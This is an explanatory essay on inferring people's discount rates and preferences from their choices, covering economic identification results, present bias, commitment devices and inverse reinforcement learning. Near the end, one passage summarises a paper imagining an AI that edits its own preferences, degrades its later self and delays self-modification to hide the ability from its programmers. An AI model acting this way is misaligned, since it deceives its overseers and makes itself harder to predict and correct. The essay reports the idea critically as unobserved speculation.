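Most researchers supply the last restriction by choosing γ themselves. Hao and colleagues report that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. Because every γ fits the observed behaviour equally well, a poor choice becomes apparent only when circumstances change and people do not respond as the model predicted.

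### Changes that affect only the future

The natural solution is to find a circumstance that changes later payoffs but not present ones, as in the case of the woman whose later benefit rose by 2. Economists call the assumption that a circumstance does this an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord give several examples from published studies. In one version of American prescription-drug insurance, patients paid 25% of the cost of further drugs until their spending for the year reached 2,510 dollars, and then 100% until it reached 5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing 2,510 dollars, whereas one who looks ahead starts earlier, even though a prescription still costs her the same on the day. In another study, drivers collected points each time they bought petrol, and bought it more often as they approached a reward. The petrol was no more useful to them than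 before, so they presumably bought it more often because the reward was closer.

Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction is not generally enough to determine the discount factor γ, although many economists had assumed it was. The restriction yields an equation in which γ is the only unknown, but the equation can have several solutions. The number of solutions is finite if we rule out values of γ very close to 1.

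Several values of the discount factor γ can fit the same behaviour because the consequences of a choice usually extend beyond the next step. A person's response to a change in the future is γ times the difference the change makes to the next situation's value, and that difference also depends on γ. The same response can therefore come from someone who cares little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. In one numerical example, an action has the same present reward in two situations, and a person takes it 50% of the time in one and 49% in the other. The predicted gap in log-odds is zero at γ = 0, rises above the observed 0.04 as γ grows, and then falls again. It matches the observed gap at both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95. If a step is a year, those are discount rates of 194% and 5%.

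In some problems, one of the actions resets the state. The later consequences then cancel out and the equation becomes linear in γ, so it has a single solution. The classic case is Harold Zurcher, a manager who decided when to replace the engines of his buses. A new engine sets the mileage back to zero, so what happens afterwards doesn't depend on the state of the old engine. But this case requires the exclusion restriction that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord themselves find questionable.

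A known end date can also reveal the rate, as long as the person's tastes stay the same. On the last day there is no future to consider, so the person's choices reveal the present rewards. The day before, the present rewards are the same, so any difference in the choices must come from concern for the future. The backward construction for the pianist avoided this result only because it let the rewards vary from date to date.

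#### A third observation

An observer who does not know the size of the later benefit can sometimes infer γ by adding a third observation. Suppose the woman's benefit arrives sometimes after one step and sometimes after two or three. If c = 10, b = 10 and γ = 0.9, her log-odds are −1, −1.9 and −2.71. They fall by 0.9 and then by 0.81, so the ratio of the second fall to the first is 0.9. If c = 4, b = 6 and γ = 0.5, her log-odds are −1, −2.5 and −3.25, with falls of 1.5 and 0.75 and a ratio of 0.5. For an exponential discounter, the ratio is always γ, whatever c and b are. Two delays would give only one fall, which any γ between 0 and 1 could produce with a suitable benefit.

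*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a firm that decides at successive dates whether to repair a machine. The value of a repair changes between dates because, for instance, a contract is running out. Comparing two dates on which the machine is in the same condition removes the immediate cost of the repair and leaves γ multiplied by an unknown change in the machine's future value. A third date supplies a second equation, which eliminates that unknown. In the paper's example with two machine conditions, the firm repairs a worn machine with probability 57.7%, then 60.2%, then 67.3%, and the method gives a γ of 0.80. With only the first two dates, any γ would fit. With more possible conditions, the method may need more dates.

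The method also shows why everyday behaviour is a poor source of information about the discount factor. If someone always behaves the same way in the same situation, whatever the date, the formula has no differences to use, and every discount factor is compatible with their behaviour. For example, an observer could watch a man go running on two mornings in three for years, in all weathers and with nothing particular coming up, and still learn nothing about his γ. Choices without lasting consequences don't reveal the discount factor either. Abbring and Daljord make this point about firms that can enter and leave a market for free. Such a firm compares today's profits with zero, so it makes the same choices at any discount rate.

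#### How far the restrictions can be trusted

An exclusion restriction may be false. Suppose the colleague doubles the bonus for the task, which raises the later benefit by 2, and the announcement also makes the work feel more respected and so 0.8 less unpleasant. For an impatient woman with γ = 0.5, the value of doing the task rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.8, the same as for a patient woman with γ = 0.9 who felt no extra respect. Abbring and Daljord explain that researchers can sometimes detect a false restriction from the data, because no value of γ solves the equation. If some value does solve it, they can't tell from the data that the restriction is wrong.

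The calculation also assumes that the woman believes the benefit will come. With c = 4, b = 6 and γ = 0.9, she would also accept 27% of the time if she thought the benefit had only a 56% chance of arriving, because 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. Raising the benefit by 2 would then raise her log-odds of accepting by 1.0, just as it would if she were certain of the benefit and had a γ of 0.5, so the test that separated the two original explanations can't separate impatience from doubt. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. An assistant would have to ask her how likely she thinks the benefit is, or give her a reason to trust the offer.

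The inference also depends on the distribution of the random terms, because a rise from 27% to 69% means a shift of 1.8 only if they have the distribution that the formula assumes. According to Abbring and Daljord, Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showed that if this distribution can take almost any form, every discount factor from 0 to 1 again fits the observed behaviour.

Weaker assumptions may still narrow the range. Hao and colleagues use assumptions about how rewards vary that most people would accept, such as that a farmer's payoff from a crop does not fall when the crop becomes more profitable on the market. They applied this approach to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For one group of fields, where corn followed corn about 40% of the time, the assumption narrowed the yearly discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848. This range is wide, equivalent to rates between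 18% and 47%, but it lies entirely below the 0.9 to 0.99 that most researchers assume.

### Several people with the same goal

Another remedy is to compare people who want the same thing and differ only in patience. In intensive care, for example, some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) model such experts as sharing one reward function but having different discount factors. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so with enough experts, few combinations of discount factors should explain all the behaviour.

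Researchers tested the idea in three small simulated worlds, including one where the experts choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. With three experts in each world, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination fitted the experts' behaviour. With two experts in the simplest world, every combination fitted, each with its own reward function. About 40% of those reward functions did badly when the researchers applied them to new tasks.

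Yao and colleagues also built two algorithms that learn the rewards and the discount factors together. The learned rewards mostly transferred well to similar tasks, but the discount factors were in the right order with the wrong values. In the simplest world, one algorithm estimated them at about 0, 0.35 and 1, which would be enough to tell who is more patient but not by how much. Rawat and Rust overstate this work when they cite it as showing that both rewards and discount factors can be identified from experts with different horizons. The evidence is a search through three simulated worlds, and Yao and colleagues list the question of when the reward function is identifiable as future work.

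Inferring the discount rate from behaviour also depends mainly on the assumption that people share the same reward. Doctors in one unit may well agree about what a good recovery is. But if two people with the same income save different amounts, they may differ in patience, or one of them may want to buy a house.

### When the rewards are known

If the rewards are known, only the discount function is left to find. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, developed a method for this case that does not require exponential discounting. It uses the moments when a person switches from one action to another. Just before a switch the old action has the higher Q, and just after it the new one does, so the two must be equal at the moment of switching. The algorithm starts from a guess about the discount function, calculates both Qs at every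 observed switch, and adjusts the guess to reduce the sum of the squared differences between them. Calculating the Qs is the hard part, because the program has to solve the person's whole planning problem for each guess, which it does approximately with a neural network.

The discount function in their tests is a two-parameter version of the hyperbola, (1 + t/β₀)^(−α₀). It describes someone who faces a constant risk of losing all future rewards but does not know how high the risk is. The longer he goes without such a loss, the lower he estimates the risk to be, and the more patient he becomes. In the first test, a simulated person decides at each moment whether to spend his income or put it in a bank account with a fluctuating interest rate. He spends at first and later switches to investing. In the second, he moves a point along a line between a small reward nearby and a larger one far away.

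Schultheis and colleagues generated the switching times from known parameters, added random noise, and then calculated the total error for a grid of possible parameters. The error was low near the true values, and the adjustments mostly pointed towards them. The method therefore works in principle on simulated people who plan perfectly and discount in the way it assumes, but it has not yet been tested on real people.

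Rewards are rarely known outside games. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants only to win the game. The researchers used that assumption to infer what the players believed about their own chances, rather than their discount rate. A known sum of money does not amount to a known reward at a known time, because people can save and borrow.

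### An assistant with one user

Most of this work uses data on many people or machines. An assistant that watches one man can compare him with others only if it assumes that they share his goals, and even then it might learn only that he is more patient than some of them. If he played a lot of games, it could use their known rewards, but his patience at chess may have little to do with his patience in saving for a pension.

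Changes that affect only the future are more promising, because an assistant often knows about them. It may have seen the email announcing that a subscription will cost more from March, or know that his loyalty points expire in June. But he may not make enough choices around such events. Suppose the assistant knows that a later benefit has risen by exactly 2 and that his log-odds were −1 before. Distinguishing γ = 0.9 from γ = 0.5 then takes about fifty offers, as above. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.95 takes about 1,900, because the acceptance rates are 69% and 71% and the gap between them must be twice the statistical error.

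Simulations by Liu and Lin suggest that realistic cases can be far worse. They generated records of seven choices each, with a true γ of 0.80, and calculated the range of discount factors consistent with the data. In the least informative design, 10,000 records typically ruled out no values, and a million records still left a range 0.74 wide. If each record were a week of one choice a day, 10,000 of them would take 192 years. A more informative design did better, but its typical error with 10,000 records was still 0.15 to 0.28, depending on the method. These results also assume that the man's tastes stay fixed while the data are collected, and that he discounts exponentially and carries out his plans, which many people do not.

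Unlike an economist with old records, an assistant can ask him what he thinks his chances are, how much he dislikes the work, and whether he would still take the task if the benefit came a month later. Rawat and Rust note that experiments can settle questions of identification that passive observation can't, because the experimenter can change people's circumstances and see how they respond. His answers would bring back the difficulties of questionnaires, such as sensitivity to wording, but a few such answers would probably narrow the range more than years of watching him.

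In the meantime, the assistant can consider several explanations and check whether they lead to different advice. Suppose it could arrange for the benefit of the 27% task to arrive on the same day as the work. If c = 10 and b = 10, the log-odds would rise to 0 and the person would accept half the time. If c = 4 and b = 6, the log-odds would rise to 2 and the person would accept 88% of the time. The task would become more attractive under both explanations, though by different amounts, so the assistant could suggest the change without knowing γ.

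## Inferring preferences from people who abandon their own plans

In the gym example from the first section, buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, the later benefits have a value of 30, and a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t). The full plan is worth 1 to a woman at the start, but once she has the membership, exercising and getting the later benefits is worth −1 to her. Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this change of mind.

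Skalse and Abate define three types of planner. A naive planner picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that she will carry it out. She buys the membership, changes her mind at the gym, and goes home without exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never buys the membership, since it would only be a loss of 1. A resolute planner buys it and exercises, because she sticks to her original plan even though she would prefer to go home once she is at the gym. All three types act the same way if they discount exponentially, so the standard models that Rawat and Rust survey don't distinguish between them.

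Suppose an observer knows the two costs and the weights, but not the benefit, b. At the start the full plan is worth b/3 − 9, which is positive if b is above 27. At the gym, exercising is worth b/2 − 16, which is positive if b is above 32. What the observer should conclude about b depends on the type of planner:

| What she does | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home at once | b below 27 | b below 32 | b below 27 |
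| Buys, then goes home | b from 27 to 32 | never happens | never happens |
| Buys and exercises | b above 32 | b above 32 | b above 27 |

Suppose the benefit b is 30. If a sophisticated woman goes home at once, an observer who takes her for naive will conclude that b is below 27 and that the plan never appealed to her. If a resolute woman exercises, the same observer will conclude that b is above 32. An observer who assumes exponential discounting will find the naive woman's behaviour the hardest to explain, because no value of b would make a consistent person pay for a membership and then leave. He has to treat her behaviour as a random slip or suppose that she enjoys owning a membership, in which case an assistant that agreed with him would renew it for her.

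Watching her for longer may not correct the mistake. Skalse and Abate also model planners who sometimes slip, using the log-odds formula from the previous section. With the rewards above, a naive woman has log-odds of +1 for buying and −1 for exercising, so she buys 73% of the time and, having bought, exercises 27% of the time. A sophisticated woman who *likes* owning a membership, with a reward of +1 for buying instead of −1, does both exactly as often. (Even an observer who knows the planner's type and discount function can't identify the rewards: costs of 1.5 and 19 with a benefit of 36 would give the naive woman the same log-odds.)

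### Inferring tastes and temptation together

An observer who does not know the type of planner can infer it along with the other unknowns. Evans and colleagues did this for simulated people who walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat.

Their method starts with a model of the walker. At each corner she is more likely to choose a direction with higher expected utility, and a noise parameter sets how often she chooses a worse one. She weights a utility d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). To value a direction, she has to predict her own later choices. A naive walker expects her later self to keep measuring delays from the present, while a sophisticated walker correctly predicts that her later self will measure them from that later moment. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at the door but less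 good for her afterwards.

In one episode, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. In another, Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. We can use invented numbers to work out what an observer can learn from these routes. Suppose k is 1, and a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, for a total of 4. The cafe is worth nothing on arrival and c a step later. The donut shop is four steps from the start, and the cafe is two steps further on.

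At the start, the donut is worth 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 and the cafe is worth c/8. At the door of the shop, the donut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the cafe is worth c/4. If Alice is naive, she set out for the cafe because c is above 8, and gave in because c is below 28. An observer can therefore infer that, without discounting, she values the cafe at least twice as much as the donut, even though she ate the donut. If Beth is sophisticated and her detour is two steps longer, the cafe is worth c/10 to her at the start. Her choice of the detour implies that c is above 10. It also implies that c is below 28, because at a higher value she could have trusted herself to walk past the shop.

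These ranges depend on k and on the donut's utilities, which a real observer would not know. Evans and colleagues therefore set up a grid of possible walkers, each with her own utilities, k, noise, type and beliefs about which restaurants are open. For each walker, their program calculated the probability that she would take the observed route. It then multiplied this by her prior probability and rescaled the results to add up to 1, to get each walker's posterior probability. From Alice's route, the program inferred that she was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she valued the cafe only slightly more than the donut shop. In the case where a noodle shop along Beth's route was closed, she might have been heading there without knowing this, and the program kept that explanation alongside the others.

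In three episodes, the same person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she preferred the cafe. She took the long detour to reach the cafe, which is hard to explain unless she was avoiding temptation. Her donut choices are easier to explain, since someone who prefers the cafe may well give in to temptation. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy behaviour. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise.

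Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same episodes. In one experiment, 120 judges knew that the walker was well informed and had already seen her go to the cafe twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best of Beth's. When judges without this background wrote their own explanations (31 for Alice, 40 for Beth), they mentioned false beliefs, or a preference for one donut shop over another, more often than temptation. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, which explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

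For the three episodes, 54% of 50 judges thought that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error is 7 points, so it can't be distinguished from an even split. It still shows that many people don't simply infer a preference from the more frequent choice. The walkers were drawings on a grid and had no real preferences to check against, so the result can't show whether the judges or the program were right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

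### Separating β from δ

Economists usually work with records of real choices, which rarely reveal as much as Beth's detour. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, released in 2025, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) asked whether exclusion restrictions can also be used to measure present bias. The people in their model are sophisticated and have quasi-hyperbolic weights. Because β and δ are both unknown, the analyst needs two restrictions and choices from at least three dates. Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from some exceptional cases, only a finite number of pairs (β, δ) then fit unlimited data.

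Limited data are much less informative. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people with β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50 who made choices on three dates, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The estimates of β and δ were scattered along the curve βδ = 0.40, so the choices determined the product fairly precisely but gave little information about how much of the discounting came from each parameter.

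At every date, people discount rewards one step away by βδ. The factor δ alone governs how they trade a future date against a later one, but when the earlier date arrives, it becomes the present and βδ applies again. For a given βδ, δ therefore affects what someone does today only through rewards two or more steps away. In the simulation, the weights on the present and the next two steps are 1, 0.40 and 0.20. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.40 has nearly the same weights, 1, 0.40 and 0.16, and Abbring and colleagues got a factor of 0.40 when they fitted an exponential model to the data.

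The difference matters for plans. A woman with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per day values tomorrow's rewards the same as an exponential discounter with a daily factor of 0.693. But she gives a reward ten days away 63% of its full weight, while the exponential discounter gives it less than 3%. An assistant that could not tell them apart would not know whether the person it serves cares about next week but has trouble starting today, or hardly cares about next week.

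Abbring and colleagues report the same imprecision for household purchases of margarine, where they use the prices of rival brands as the restrictions. They had to leave those estimates out of the released version because the data are proprietary. An earlier analysis of the purchases assumed exponential discounting and found a weekly discount factor of 0.41. If shoppers discounted everything at that rate, they would care less than 3% as much about next month as about today. Present bias or a lack of interest in future margarine prices might explain the low figure better, but a single discount factor can't distinguish between them.

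According to Abbring and colleagues, exclusion restrictions capture reversals only indirectly. Assuming no present bias (β = 1), the analyst can use the first restriction to determine δ and check whether that δ also satisfies the second. A mismatch is evidence of a reversal, but each restriction compares whole sequences of expected choices, and the mismatch may be small. The method also assumes that people are sophisticated and does not readily extend to naive people. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang tried to allow for partial naivety in a study of mammogram decisions, but Abbring and Daljord showed that the study's main proof of identification was incorrect.

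### Paying to have fewer options

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people are willing to restrict their own future choices. Suppose the gym offers the sophisticated woman a contract that fines her 5 if she buys a membership and then doesn't exercise. Once at the gym, she would value exercising at −1 and going home at −5, so she would exercise. She foresees this, so buying the membership is now worth 1 to her instead of −1, and she signs. She would pay up to 1 for the contract.

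A naive woman would not pay for the contract, because she expects to exercise anyway. A resolute woman or an exponential discounter would not pay either, because she really would exercise. Signing indicates that the woman expects to change her mind and would rather be held to her plan. It also indicates that she values the benefit at more than 27, or she would not want the plan, and at less than 32, or she would not need the fine. If she could choose the fine, the smallest that would work is 1, the amount by which she expects to prefer going home. An estimate of the product βδ cannot provide this information, because an exponential discounter can have the same product and would never pay to lose an option.

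The main limitation is that a lack of interest in the contract is ambiguous. It may come from a woman who will exercise anyway or from a naive woman who won't, and the naive woman most needs help. A sophisticated woman may also refuse for good reasons. If illness has a chance p of keeping her away and making her pay the fine, the plan is worth 1 − 4.5p to her at the start, so she should refuse if p is above 22%. Others might sign because of a discount or a persuasive salesman. Abbring and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet formally used commitment to identify a model of this kind.

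### Bias or preference

Even a signed contract reveals a preference only if we assume that people who pay to give up an option think they are better off without it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't avoid making some assumption of this kind.

We can describe a person by a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns what he wants into behaviour and includes all his biases. Consider a man who smokes every day and says he wishes he could stop. Even if an observer knew exactly what he would do in every possible situation, several pairs of reward function and planner would predict the same behaviour. The natural explanation is that he wants to be healthy and nicotine tempts him. But he might also want nothing, and have a planner that produces this behaviour whatever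 he wants. He might get one unit of reward for whatever he does in each situation, and be perfectly rational. Or he might lose one unit for everything he does, and be perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option. Any reward function fits his behaviour if it is combined with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway.

In the previous section, the observer knew everything about how the person planned except the discount factor, and every discount factor fitted the data. If the observer knows nothing about how the person plans, every reward function fits too. More observations can't help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

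When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three odd explanations of the smoker each need only a line or two more than that description, so they are among the simplest. Taking the program's running time into account as well does not change this.

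The opposite of the natural explanation is nearly as short. If we reverse everything the smoker wants, and also reverse how he acts on his wants, the two changes cancel out and the explanation predicts the same behaviour. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a man who pursues his health with some lapses from one who wants to ruin it and is very bad at doing so.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex than the odd ones. A complete account of someone's biases would have to explain details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes. These considerations make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it, and the argument about opposites does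 not depend on it.

The problem would not matter if the observer only wanted to predict the smoker's behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares it to having two theories of physics that always give the same predictions, where it makes no practical difference which one we use. But an assistant that wants to help the smoker has to choose, because one explanation implies hiding his cigarettes and another implies buying him more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever the assistant does, the outcome is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits his behaviour.

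### What an observer can add to behaviour

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and weaknesses constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions are partly about what counts as acting reasonably. Evans and colleagues relied on them too. Their program could reach 0.59 only because its grid contained people who pursue what they want, subject to noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and no walkers who hate both restaurants and plan backwards. The impossibility result therefore leaves room for useful inference, but shows that the conclusions depend on assumptions the data can't confirm.

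What people say about themselves is another source of information. If a smoker says he wants to stop, most of us would count this as evidence of temptation. That inference assumes that people usually mean what they say about their wants, because strictly speaking the statement is just more behaviour, and any reward function can be combined with a planner that produces both the statement and the smoking. The assumption is reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. In experiments on a puzzle about gambles, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The smoker might likewise give one answer after breakfast and another when he craves a cigarette, and which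 of them should count is a separate, ethical question.

We could also infer preferences from how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet either because she wants to win money or because she is attracted to her opponent and wants to lose to him. If her decision procedure estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, we would conclude she wanted the money. If it estimated them from her opponent's confidence and called when they were poor, we would conclude she wanted to lose. But this requires knowing what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

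#### Learning the bias from data

A program could try to learn how a person plans instead of assuming a particular bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with simulated people in a grid world, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That doesn't rule out the possibility that the person consistently pursues the opposite of what he wants, so they needed a further assumption. In one version, the program first saw tasks in which it knew what the person wanted, learned how he planned from those, and then used this to infer what he wanted in other tasks. In the other, the program initially assumed that he planned nearly perfectly, then adjusted its model of his planning.

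Learning how the person planned led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But to learn it, Shah and colleagues had to approximate the exact planning calculations with a neural network, and the resulting errors were far larger than the gain. Better networks might make the errors smaller than the gain. It would still be doubtful that real people always plan the same way, since someone may be sophisticated about food and naive about deadlines.

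People abandon plans for reasons other than present bias, and an assistant that assumes the wrong bias can do real damage. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, a common error known as the planning fallacy. An assistant that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she stayed up because she enjoys writing at night, and might delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

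#### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect what an observer infers about the person's wants. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, in the worst case, an almost perfect model can still lead to a badly wrong reward function. But the proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model in exactly the choices the observer saw. They also prove that, under a condition that rules out such cases, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so improving the model lowers this upper limit.

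The condition is roughly that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising that reward further will not make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that many biases satisfied it in simulations, and that small model errors also led to small reward errors with demonstrations from real people. However, temptation can break the condition. Suppose the donut in Beth's example is worth x on arrival instead of 10, and the cafe is worth 12. If x is below 6, she can resist and takes the straight road past the shop. If x is between 6 and 11, she takes the detour. If x is above 11, the donut is the better choice even from the start, and she takes the straight road again. Hong and colleagues also assume that unlimited data would identify a single reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann deny this for an observer who knows nothing about how people plan. The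 result from Hong and colleagues is therefore reassuring only after the observer has made enough assumptions to avoid that problem.

#### When a known bias helps

A bias can make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. If he knows that a woman is naive, and she buys a gym membership but never uses it, he can infer that she values the benefit at between 27 and 32. A resolute woman with the same preferences would exercise, and he would learn only that she values the benefit at more than 27.

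In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in simulations. In one, a driver had to merge between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much he cared about speed. One who planned only three steps ahead merged if he cared little about speed, but if he cared a lot he tried to overtake by going off the road. A program had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. For the far-sighted driver, its average score was equivalent to giving the correct set a probability of 25%, which is no better than guessing. For the short-sighted driver, it was equivalent to 50%. In small randomly generated problems, almost every type of irrationality tested made behaviour more informative at some strength, although extreme versions often made it less informative.

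This advantage can disappear if the observer gets the bias wrong. When the program treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But it usually did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, and it still did better if it confused two forms of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people because they would have had no independent way to check what real people wanted.

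The gym example shows why the type of bias can matter more than its exact strength. If an observer knows that the woman with the unused membership is naive, but sets k at 0.8 instead of the true 1, he will infer that she values the benefit of exercise at between 25.7 and 28.8. That is slightly below the true value of 30, but much more accurate than concluding that she enjoys owning memberships.

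## Why designers set the rate themselves

Most designers pick the discount factor γ themselves, often before the system has any users, and never try to find out how a user discounts. They do so for computational reasons, to keep an agent's plans stable, or to limit what a capable system could gain from a long scheme. Some of these reasons are stronger arguments than others against copying a person's rate.

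### γ as a technical device

If one policy earns a reward of 1 per step forever and another earns 2, both totals are infinite, so the totals don't show which policy is better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20.

Discounting also makes learning converge. Many programs estimate the value of a situation by starting with a guess and repeatedly replacing it with the reward now plus γ times the guess for the next situation. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, γ is 0.9 and the first guess is 0. The guesses rise from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and on towards the true value of 10, and each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. Removing 99% of the error takes 44 rounds. With γ = 0.99 it takes about 460, and with γ = 1 the guesses grow without limit.

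A lower γ can also help when data are scarce. If a program overestimates the reward of a situation by 0.1 per step and expects to stay there, its estimate of the total is too high by 10 with γ = 0.99 but only by 1 with γ = 0.9. The lower factor gives less weight to real later rewards too, so it helps only while it removes more error than it adds. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish two factors. The evaluation factor defines success at the task, and the learning program uses the guidance factor, a term from a 2015 paper by Nan Jiang and others.

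For a common family of learning methods, they prove that lowering the guidance factor from γₑ to γ has the same effect as keeping γₑ and penalising large value estimates, apart from a rescaling of the rewards and the learning speed. The penalty is (γₑ − γ)/2γ times the square of the estimate, so going from 0.99 to 0.9 is the same as a penalty of 0.05 times the square. They also measured how accurately values were estimated at a factor of 0.99 in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. A lower guidance factor greatly improved the estimates when there were few data, especially if the data covered all the squares evenly. An ordinary statistical penalty unrelated to time worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from cautious estimates rather than impatience.

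A γ can also represent risk. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent with a 1% chance of dying at every step, and no interest in what happens afterwards, should use a γ of 0.99 even if it is perfectly patient. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists expressing time preference, modelling an unknown end date and reducing errors as separate uses of γ. So a γ of 0.99 in a program doesn't show that anybody cares 1% less about each later step.

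A designer can still copy a person's rate by using it as the evaluation factor and choosing whichever guidance factor produces the best learning. This is awkward only when the person has no pure time preference, because setting γ = 1 in an endless task again leads to infinite totals. The designer could then give the task an end date, or adopt Shane Legg and Hutter's proposal to drop discounting and consider only environments whose total reward is finite.

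### Agents that disagree with their later selves

Copying the shape of a person's discounting is riskier than copying its level. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) imagine an advanced AI that gives a reward t days away the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t). This AI changes its mind like the man offered 100 or 110 dollars. Suppose it will have to choose on Tuesday between 16 units of reward that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers the 30, because the options are worth 8 and 10 to it, but on Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it prefers the 16.

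A woman in this position might sign a contract with her gym. A program that can edit its own code could instead change the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday m is 1, the two rewards are again worth 8 and 10, and the program waits. The program has a reason to make the edit because it gains 2 by Monday's weights.

After the edit, the AI gradually stops discounting like the person it copied. On the first day it gives tomorrow half the weight of today, as he does. After 99 days, its weights on today and tomorrow are 1/100 and 1/101, so tomorrow counts for 99% as much as today, while he still gives tomorrow half the weight of today. The AI has become far more patient than he is, though nobody decided that it should.

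The AI might not edit its preferences, for instance because its creators had blocked such edits or because it disliked changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy think it might then control its later self in other ways, such as by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. A later self that knew it had become less capable might follow the old plan for fear of making a worse decision. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an AI might delay editing its preferences to hide from its programmers that it could. Nobody has observed these behaviours, but all of them would make the system harder to predict.

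They also argue that if an AI's preferences emerged unpredictably, those preferences would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument is weaker, since training does not pick a discount function at random. Their warning about AIs that take their preferences from people is more convincing, because many people's preferences are already inconsistent. They urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences where possible.

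Inconsistency can also do damage without self-modification. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts rewards at the present step and the next one in full, and ignores everything later. At the first step it prefers to wait for the 2/3, at the second it prefers to wait for the 3/4, and so on, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step, where the discounted reward is highest.

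This agent could do better by treating its later selves as opponents in a game. It should wait if it expects its next self to stop, and stop now otherwise. But two policies fit that reasoning, stopping at odd steps or stopping at even steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists under fairly general conditions, and they see the lack of a unique one as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

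Plans can stay consistent without exponential discounting, as long as the relative weight of any two future dates never changes. Strotz's theorem covers weights that depend only on distance from the present, and Lattimore and Hutter extend it to weights that change with an agent's age. The condition holds for an agent that ignores everything after 31 December and for the edited weights in the Monday example, but not for an agent that always ignores everything more than a month away. Small departures from the condition, such as a rounding error in γ, do little harm because the loss is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next.

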